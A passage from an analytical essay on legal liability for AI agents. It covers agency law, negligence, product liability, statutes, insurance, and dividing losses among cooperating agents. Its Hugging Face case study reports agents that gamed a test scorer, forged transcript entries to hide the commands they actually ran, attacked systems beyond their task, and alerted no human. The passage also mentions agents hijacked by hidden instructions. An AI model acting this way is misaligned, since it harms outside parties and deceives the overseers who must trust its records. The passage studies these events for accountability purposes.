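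The agent's own claim to have authority isn't enough to make the shop liable. If a fraudster copies the shop's website and puts a fake refund agent on the copy, the shop has done nothing to make the customer believe that the agent acts for it. The shop may still be liable if it knew about the copy, knew that customers might rely on it, and took no reasonable steps to warn them.

The shop's liability for the promise depends on what the shop led the customer to expect, as well as on the written instruction and the access it gave the agent. A company that limits its agent to payments of $200 but advertises it as able to "resolve any refund" could be bound by the agent's promise of a larger refund, even if the agent had no technical means of paying it.

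An agent's apparent authority can also continue after its token is revoked. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. A user who withdraws her purchasing agent's authority should therefore notify the sellers it has been dealing with, as well as updating the software that checks its tokens.

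A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal is then bound as if the agent had actual authority all along (DeMott, *Ratification*). If the manager reads the chat and tells the customer that the shop will honour the promise, the shop can't later rely on the $200 limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) mentions a business owner who honoured the wrong prices their AI customer service had quoted.

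Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so a shop does not approve every promise in a log nobody has read. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes another limit, from a case over an advertising text message. The court held that the defendants could not ratify the act of a sender who was not their agent. A shop might similarly argue that it could not ratify a program's promise because the program was not its agent. The customer's best reply would be that the manager's message was a new promise by the shop itself.

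### Liability for an employee's wrongs

The leak of the bank details is a tort, a wrong for which the customer can sue without a contract. If a human clerk had carelessly sent the email while handling her refund, the shop would be vicariously liable, even if it had chosen and trained the clerk well. Vicarious liability covers torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all.

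Vicarious liability therefore extends well beyond authorised acts. The shop would have to pay even though it never authorised the clerk to send bank details to strangers. Of the agency doctrines, vicarious liability comes closest to the wide reading of responsibility, under which a party that puts an agent to work is responsible for more than the acts it approved.

The Restatement counts an agent as an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does its work. This requirement is difficult to apply to software. Kolt warns that applying it naively would reward companies for giving up control, because an operator would be liable for less the more autonomous its agent was.

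Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. A company that hires an AI vendor can usually end the contract, switch off features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Chang acknowledges that some courts require more control before they treat an agent as an employee. A federal appeals court has distinguished the minimal control that makes someone an agent from the much more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee. If the shop uses another company's agent and can change little about it, a court may find an independent contractor relationship, and the shop would not usually be vicariously liable for the contractor's torts.

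Scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to software. Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) that employment is a better analogy for AI than products, animals or electronic persons, and that it would give victims a remedy while letting the industry develop. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that agency requires both sides to agree, and a language model can't genuinely agree. They still think that negligence, possibly with vicarious liability, may suit agents better as they become more autonomous and more like a service. Desai and Riedl object to importing rules made for humans, who respond to incentives and penalties. They would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent.

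Ayres and Balkin avoid most of this dispute. They argue that the people and companies that use AI are the responsible parties, and that the law should judge the AI's conduct by objective standards, not by its intent. Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. This is the most convincing answer in the shop's case, because the customer could not choose whether a clerk or a program would handle her bank details.

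Comparing an agent to a clerk also helps when the agent is hijacked. A clerk who is tricked while doing his job is still doing his job. The same should hold for the shop's agent if it obeys instructions hidden in the stranger's message, though the shop might argue that the agent was then serving the stranger.

### Carelessness

The customer can also argue that the shop itself was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and this harmed her. The Restatement, as Kolt summarises it, makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Here the shop gave a refund agent access to full bank details, although the agent only needed to refund the card used for the purchase. A mandate, a spending cap or a review log can therefore be evidence of what the shop did or failed to do.

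How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian say that an agent that designs a public library, chooses the materials and orders them needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. They would treat a shop's choice of agent as a question of negligent selection. If that agent then picked other agents to help it, the shop's failure to monitor those choices would more likely count as negligent supervision.

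A principal is normally liable only for foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The limit may protect deployers less than it seems to, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, such as harm from an agent obeying a stranger.

Kolt also worries about the standard of care. The law expects more of agents with special skills, so a court might hold a specialised medical or financial agent to a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work. Large developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety. Judging an agent by the task its deployer gave it would remove much of the incentive to avoid specialised agents.

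The customer's biggest problem is often proof, because the shop and its supplier hold the logs. Gabison and Xian note that if a system is too opaque, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are firmer.

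### Defective software

If the leak came from a flaw in the agent, the customer may have a claim against the developer. Under US law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. Liability is usually strict, so the customer has to prove the defect but not carelessness. When judging a design, though, courts often ask whether a safer alternative existed.

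First she has to persuade the court that the agent is a product. If it is a service, she will usually have to prove negligence. Gabison and Xian describe whether an agent is a product or a service as a question of fact that courts decide case by case. A hosted agent that its developer updates every week has features of both.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect that appears later if a software update under its control caused the defect.

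The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

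However, the directive would probably not help the laptop customer. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy. The developer could be liable if an agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it broke a promise or exposed her bank details. When refund and purchasing agents fail, they mostly cause financial losses, so the directive will often not apply.

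### Duties in statutes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would defeat the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law similarly says that using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking the law.

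Under AB 316, the customer still has to prove her claim, and the shop can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that the law doesn't settle which company is responsible when several companies' systems interact. That gap matters less when only one agent and one shop are involved.

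Some older statutes make an agent liable in its own right. Title VII, the US law against discrimination at work, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of the employer. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and received only rejections, often within minutes. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal court let him proceed with the claim that Workday's tools had a discriminatory effect, because the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

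The agent in that case is Workday itself, not its software, so the court did not need to treat a program as a person. In May 2025 the court also gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of older applicants to pursue a related age discrimination claim. Workday disclosed that its platform processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither order establishes that the software discriminated, but a vendor whose agent makes decisions for a customer can't assume that only the customer will face a claim.

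Other statutes limit what a user can authorise. In March 2026 a federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from entering users' Amazon accounts. PYMNTS reports that the court found that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the users' permission was not enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. By June the case was before an appeals court.

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers of systems for these uses must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems,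 2 August 2028.

A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk even then. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the Act gives an injured customer no claim for damages. Srinivasan adds that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers fits agents poorly, because an agent can call another company's tool that neither of them planned for.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The customer's $30,000 claim therefore depends on national law and on data protection law, which entitles people to compensation when a company mishandles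 their personal data.

### Moving the loss by contract

The party that compensates the customer may not be the one that finally bears the loss. Suppose the shop pays her the $30,000, and a faulty update from its AI vendor caused the leak. How much the shop can recover from the vendor depends partly on their contract. A cap sets a maximum, often the fees for the past year, so a shop that pays the vendor $6,000 a year might recover only that much. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and one that covers this leak could return the full $30,000. A disclaimer excludes the vendor's responsibility altogether, which could leave the shop with the whole loss.

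| Terms of the contract | Vendor pays | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and the vendor is at fault | $30,000 | $0 |
| Cap of one year's fees | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Indemnity that is subject to the cap | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Indemnity that is exempt from the cap | $30,000 | $0 |
| Disclaimer of all liability | $0 | $30,000 |

A generous-looking indemnity can therefore add nothing if the liability cap applies to it. It is also worth no more than the vendor can afford to pay.

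None of these terms affects the customer's claim against the shop. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that agreements between a business and its vendor do not bind consumers or regulators. It adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a party that designed the agent or controlled it in practice. A notice beside the chat window that "answers may be wrong" may give the shop little protection, since the shop is inviting customers to rely on those answers.

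Gabison and Xian defend contracts as a way to divide these risks, because a provider can't predict every use of its agent and may refuse to accept unlimited liability. But they think legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable by default, so the parties know what they are bargaining over. A small shop also has little bargaining power. If it has to accept a vendor's standard terms, it will bear losses from a system it couldn't inspect or repair.

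Shared standard terms might help settle who is responsible. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms for deals between businesses, although the European Law Institute had not adopted the May draft.

### What insurers cover

If the shop can't afford to pay a successful claim, the customer may depend on its insurance. A standard US general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as defamation in advertising, but usually not a broken promise about a refund. The shop would look to professional liability or cyber insurance to cover that or the leaked bank details.

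Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harms arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the shop may be covered, but the insurer could argue that it didn't mean to accept the risk.

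Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims and losses when an AI system performs worse than the insurer expected. If tests before the policy began showed that the refund agent answered 95% of questions correctly, a fall to 85% might trigger a payment, but a single bad promise within the expected 5% might not. The shop would then have to pay for its ordinary errors itself and would be insured only against a serious decline.

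An insurer can also influence how a company uses its agents by asking for caps, logs and tests before it sets a price. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk, which is harder when many claims can arrive at once. House fires rarely happen all at once, but thousands of shops may use agents built on the same model, and a faulty update could cause claims from all of them in one week.

### Duties to report

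People can't claim for a harm they don't know about. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but nobody told the government until September, according to the trade publication Information Age (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

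Australia's law on reporting data breaches was not designed for this situation. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that suspects a serious breach of the personal information it holds has 30 days to assess it. If serious harm is likely, it must notify the regulator and the people affected. The duty falls on whoever holds the information, in this case the Australian side. OpenAI was best placed to know what the agent had done, but it may have had no duty to report under that scheme unless the agent brought back personal information. If the effects were as minor as the prime minister suggested, the breach may not have met the threshold for notification anyway.

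European data protection law has a partial solution. A supplier that processes data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, and the company then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. This would work for the shop and its AI vendor because they already have a relationship. It would not have helped when OpenAI's agent entered the system of an organisation that had never arranged to use it.

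A better rule would require an agent's operator to notify the owner of any system the agent enters without permission, within a fixed number of days of discovering the entry. This duty should fall on the operator because the operator holds the agent's logs and could have limited where it went. It should apply regardless of how serious the harm is, because often only the system's owner can judge that.

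### Strict liability

Some scholars would simplify this with strict liability, which makes someone liable whether or not anyone was careless. Suppose the refund agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $30,000 leak. A precaution that costs $500 a year would cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected annual loss from $1,200 to $300. Since the precaution saves an expected $900 a year for $500, a reasonable shop would take it, and either negligence or strict liability would give the shop a reason to do so.

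Under negligence, a careful shop doesn't have to pay the remaining $300, so its customers bear that loss. Under strict liability, the shop pays it, which raises the agent's annual cost to the shop from $500 to $800 in precautions and expected claims. If the agent saves the shop $700 a year compared with a clerk who never leaks anything, the shop will use the agent under negligence but not under strict liability. Strict liability gives the better result here because the agent's full cost is greater than its benefit.

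Gabison and Xian report the common argument for holding developers strictly liable, which is that AI systems are opaque and users may be unable to detect a defect or to fix one they find. They object that developers can't foresee every use and may be unwilling to accept a risk they can't measure. A developer that pays for every leak would also have to charge careful shops for the mistakes of careless ones, unless it could tell them apart.

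Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. This is close to the principle that responsibility should follow authority, although the second criterion would sometimes make a company pay because it is rich. In the bank details case, the shop is the better party to hold liable first. It decided to use an agent, chose what the agent could read, and has a direct relationship with the customer. If a defect caused the harm, the shop could then recover its losses from the developer, provided their contract allows this.

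Britain has adopted something similar for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. But the scheme relies on compulsory motor insurance, which has no equivalent for refund agents.

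### Legal personhood

A more radical proposal is to make the agent a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Powell supports this for systems that can operate in unfamiliar conditions and react to events that nobody anticipated. He argues that personhood should depend on moral recognition of autonomy. Failing that, he would accept an indirect route proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which an AI system controls a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would be the legal person. Powell concedes that state legislatures could easily amend their laws to prevent this.

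Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples are Roman associations, Hindu idols and modern corporations. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. Supporters of legal status for agents can cite companies as a precedent, but giving an agent that status would not put an identifiable human in charge of it.

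In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also argue that personhood is unnecessary. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct. A court can attribute the refund agent's promise to the shop without deciding whether the agent has rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker's account of their argument, those responsible might include developers, deployers, integrators and users. *Moffatt* supports their view, since the tribunal held the airline responsible without giving the chatbot any legal status.

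The best practical argument for legal personhood for agents is that an agent with its own money or insurance could pay victims directly, even when nobody can establish which human was at fault. But whoever funds the agent would have an incentive to provide as little as possible. A shop could give its agent $1,000, let it handle thousands of customers' bank details, and leave a customer with a $30,000 claim to sue an entity that could never pay it. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but they could just as easily place that requirement on the shop.

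## Dividing responsibility among cooperating agents

Someone injured by an AI agent can often find one company to sue, but other companies' agents may have contributed to the harm. The companies then have to settle how much of the loss each will bear. Dividing the loss is simplest when each company hired the next under a contract.

### Recovering a loss along a chain

Suppose company A hires B's agent to prepare customs papers for a shipment, and B's agent hires C's agent to look up the tariff code. C's agent gives the wrong code, B's agent doesn't notice, and A, which has no contract with C, loses $10,000 while the goods sit in port.

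Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability in such a chain should be recursive. Each party is liable to its client for the whole task it accepted, even if a subcontractor caused the failure. A therefore recovers $10,000 from B, and B claims against C under their agreement. If that agreement caps C's liability at $2,000, B bears the other $8,000.

When A delegates work to B and B delegates part of it to C, each party checks the work of the one it hired. C's agent signs a statement of what it did. B's agent verifies C's work and sends A that statement along with its own. A then checks B's part of the work and whether B properly checked C's. A needs some reason to trust B's checking, such as a certificate from an outside auditor. Tomašev and colleagues note that B may not want A to know who its supplier is, which will be hard to reconcile with handing over C's signed statement.

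The final division depends on each contract in the chain and on whether each party can pay.

| Situation | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| C's liability capped at $2,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| B's liability capped at $5,000 and C's at $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| C's liability capped at $2,000, and B has only $1,000 of its own | $7,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

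The last row assumes that B pays A everything it collects from C. If B went bankrupt, its other creditors would compete for that money and A would probably get less.

B chose C, accepted the cap and could have checked the code, so making B bear $8,000 for C's mistake fits the principle that responsibility should follow authority. However, the cap gives C less reason to be careful. Suppose a second check would cost C $200 per shipment and cut the chance of a wrong code from 5% to 1%. The check would reduce the expected loss by $400, so it is worth paying for. C would save only $80, so it won't do the check voluntarily. B would save $320, so it should pay C for the check, provided it can confirm that C does it.

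Recursive liability works only between parties with contracts. If C's agent had instead leaked the home address of one of A's customers, the customer would have no contract with B or C and would have to rely on negligence or data protection law.

### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, the user can't be expected to inspect a subcontractor four steps away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding liability firebreaks, which are points fixed by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the agent's owner accepts the liability.

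Suppose B's agent reaches a firebreak before hiring C's agent. If there is a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss and B can recover only $2,000 from C, accepting liability costs B an expected $80 per shipment. B could add $80 to its price, find a subcontractor with a higher liability cap, or have its agent stop and ask. With a firebreak, someone therefore has to price the risk before the work goes ahead.

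Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as financial trades. Firebreaks also make sense where work passes to a different owner, since each owner can inspect only its own agents. But a firebreak at every handoff would produce so many requests that users would approve them without reading them.

Both options can fail. B's promise to cover a $10,000 loss is worth little if B has only $1,000, so the contract should require insurance or proof of funds. If the agent stops and asks instead, the user may approve a subcontractor she has never heard of and be blamed for a risk she couldn't judge. The request should at least identify the new party, the proposed action and the largest possible loss. The proposal has not been tested, and it doesn't specify how large a risk should trigger a firebreak.

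### Measuring each agent's contribution

Some groups of agents decide together, so there is no chain to follow. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure each member's contribution in their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*. For each agent, they find the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before that agent's own choice became decisive. If this number is k, then

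degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose five agents vote on whether to release goods to a new buyer, three votes are enough, and the buyer turns out to be a fraudster. If the vote is 5–0, no agent's vote was decisive, because the goods would have been released without it. Two other agents would have to switch sides, making the vote 3–2, before one agent's switch could stop the release. So k is 2, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the vote is 3–2, each agent in the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. The two agents that voted against the release have a degree of zero.

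These degrees don't add up to one, so they can't be used directly to divide a bill, but the Shapley value can. For this vote, if the agents in favour arrived one at a time, each agent's share would be the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival completes the majority.

| Vote | Degree of responsibility, each agent in favour | Total of the degrees | Shapley share, each agent in favour | Share of a $15,000 loss |
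|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/5 | $3,000 |
| 4–1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | $3,750 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | $5,000 |

The Shapley value also works when some agents have more power than others. Suppose a fraudulent payment needs an orchestrator's approval and a request from either of two sub-agents, and all three take part. The orchestrator completes the required pair in four of the six possible orders of arrival and each sub-agent in one, so their Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Their degrees of responsibility are 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

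Neither measure accounts for fault or ability to pay. Both sub-agents get 1/6 even if one owner ignored warnings that its agent was making false requests and the other tested its agent carefully. A formula may also assign two thirds of a loss to a company with no money.

Chockler and Halpern partly address fault with a "degree of blame", which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted. If an agent considered a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote equally likely, its degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame would be 2/3. Applying this measure to an AI agent would require someone to establish what the agent expected, and the result still wouldn't show whether its owner had been careless.

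Each party's share of responsibility can also change if the calculation counts owners instead of agents. Suppose one company owns four of the five agents, another owns the fifth, and the vote is 5–0. Counting agents gives the first company 80% of the responsibility and the second 20%. But if each company's agents always vote together, the first company could have released the goods alone and the second company's vote made no difference, so counting owners gives shares of 100% and 0%. Counting owners is usually better, because owners are the ones who pay, and they could otherwise reduce their share by doing the same work with fewer agents.

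Experiments on accountability among agents have mostly studied how to change the agents' behaviour. The Adaptive Accountability Framework, for example, keeps a ledger of how agents influence outcomes, looks for harmful patterns such as hoarding, and adjusts the rewards of the agents involved. Its tests used networks of 10 to 100 simulated agents. Such simulations can show whether an intervention reduces hoarding, but not who should pay for a loss, because the agents have no owners, contracts or bank accounts.

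### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI.

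OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be beaten this way. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a place where it could leave messages for other agents and asked for ideas. More than 50 agents were using this message board within hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

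The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without attacking the programs, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. They therefore organised projects to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

One of these projects led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. None of them tried to alert a human.

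Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

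#### Which agent was responsible?

The agent that started the board is an obvious candidate for responsibility. It also asked whether anyone had access to Hugging Face, which set off the search that led to the attack. But a similar group might still have formed if this agent had never run, because other agents had started a less popular board several hours earlier, and agents had used another in June.

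A second candidate is PHASEONE[big], an agent with the same task as the first and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and organised hundreds of other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it, sometimes through other agents. But it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and it stopped pursuing it when its search there found nothing useful.

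These assignments resembled a delegation chain, but PHASEONE[big] had no authority over the other agents to pass on. Each agent's authority came from the task OpenAI had given it. The agents nevertheless developed their own rules, including "hold" and "veto". When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. Vetoes were not always an effective check. Another agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

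Most of the 700 agents would each have a tiny degree of responsibility. If any 100 of them would have been enough for the attack, 600 others would have to drop out before one agent became decisive, so each agent's degree is 1/601, or about 0.17%. OpenAI's degree is 1, because it launched all of the agents and this attack would not have happened without that decision.

Hugging Face would also score 1 if fixing a single weakness in its systems would have prevented the attack, so the formula can give the same score to the company that ran the agents and the company they attacked. The two can be distinguished by their authority over the agents, because OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, decided where they ran and could shut them down, while Hugging Face could do none of these things.

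A Shapley calculation would be even harder because it requires estimating what each possible subset of the 700 agents would have done. Nobody could test those estimates without attacking Hugging Face again or building a realistic copy of it.

#### What the records could show

OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, and none had times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the timing.

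The agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, so that they would appear to have earned their flags. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All those the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The researchers looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but they could not rule them out because a good forgery would be hard to see.

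The names on the message board were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of July 13 at least 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. Agents could use the signatures to check whether two messages were signed with the same key, but not to determine which agent had first claimed a name. In one case, an agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

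Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of this material themselves. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, with an estimated $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes in its analysis and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have detected one.

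Evidence like this is good enough to support the main findings about the group, but it would be a poor basis for dividing costs among 700 agents. Nobody needs to do that here, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. A false entry that blamed one agent for another's act would not change who was accountable. If the agents had belonged to 20 companies, the same entry could have moved a loss from one company to another.

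Punishing individual agents would probably not have prevented the attack. Some were willing to fail their own tasks to help the others. One was told to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Many of the volunteers thought their own chances were already ruined, so the threat of a bad score could hardly deter them, just as the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company with no assets. OpenAI did have something to lose and could have changed the test.

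### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also names up to 100 unidentified defendants, so the state can add others later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The state holds the organisation responsible for the conditions in which all the agents worked, so it doesn't need to show which agents did what.

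The state makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. The second is public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that other people should not have to pay to protect themselves from it.

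Both claims depend heavily on what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

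The timeline in Wijk and colleagues gives this argument some support. Agents used an unauthorised message board on June 26. On July 4, their heavy use of an internal system caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, and agents began to communicate again the next day. But the researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings don't establish whether OpenAI was careless. A court would also need to know how much OpenAI understood about the agents' communication before it restarted the tests.

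The state also relies on a wider pattern of incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases in the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The pattern is particularly important for the nuisance claim because the attack ended in July, and the state has a stronger case for a court order if it can show that the danger continues.

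OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general's office. But the complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

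The point about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that no reasonable precaution would have contained the agents. By itself, though, it is close to the excuse that someone else would have done the same. It may even help the state, because a danger that every major lab has identified is easier to foresee. AB 316, the California law on AI defences, should prevent OpenAI from arguing simply that the agents acted autonomously. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

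The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be $3.5 million. If it counted every person who was misled, the penalty could be far larger.

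None of these penalties would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. The case may establish that OpenAI is responsible for what its swarm did, but it won't settle how different owners should divide a victim's loss when their agents cooperate.

### Dividing a loss between different owners

Suppose companies X, Y and Z connect their agents to plan deliveries, with X running the system. The agents flood a supplier's website with requests and shut it down for a day, costing the supplier $90,000. A court finds X and Y each 40% at fault and Z 20%. Y is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

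Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole $90,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. A third approach, a form of enterprise liability, makes the organisation that runs the swarm pay for all the harm the swarm causes. That organisation can then try to recover some of the money from the other owners.

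| Rule | Supplier bears | X bears | Y bears | Z bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $36,000 | $36,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Joint and several | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Enterprise, with X running the swarm | $0 | $72,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

The second row assumes that X and Z divide Y's missing $36,000 in proportion to their own fault, so X pays $24,000 of it and Z $12,000. The third assumes that X can recover 20% of the loss from Z under their contract.

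Proportional liability seems fairest to the companies, but it makes the supplier, which neither chose Y nor connected to its agent, bear the cost of Y's bankruptcy. It also gives companies a reason to put their riskiest agents into small subsidiaries with little money. A court would have to decide how much each company contributed, and the records may not be good enough for that.

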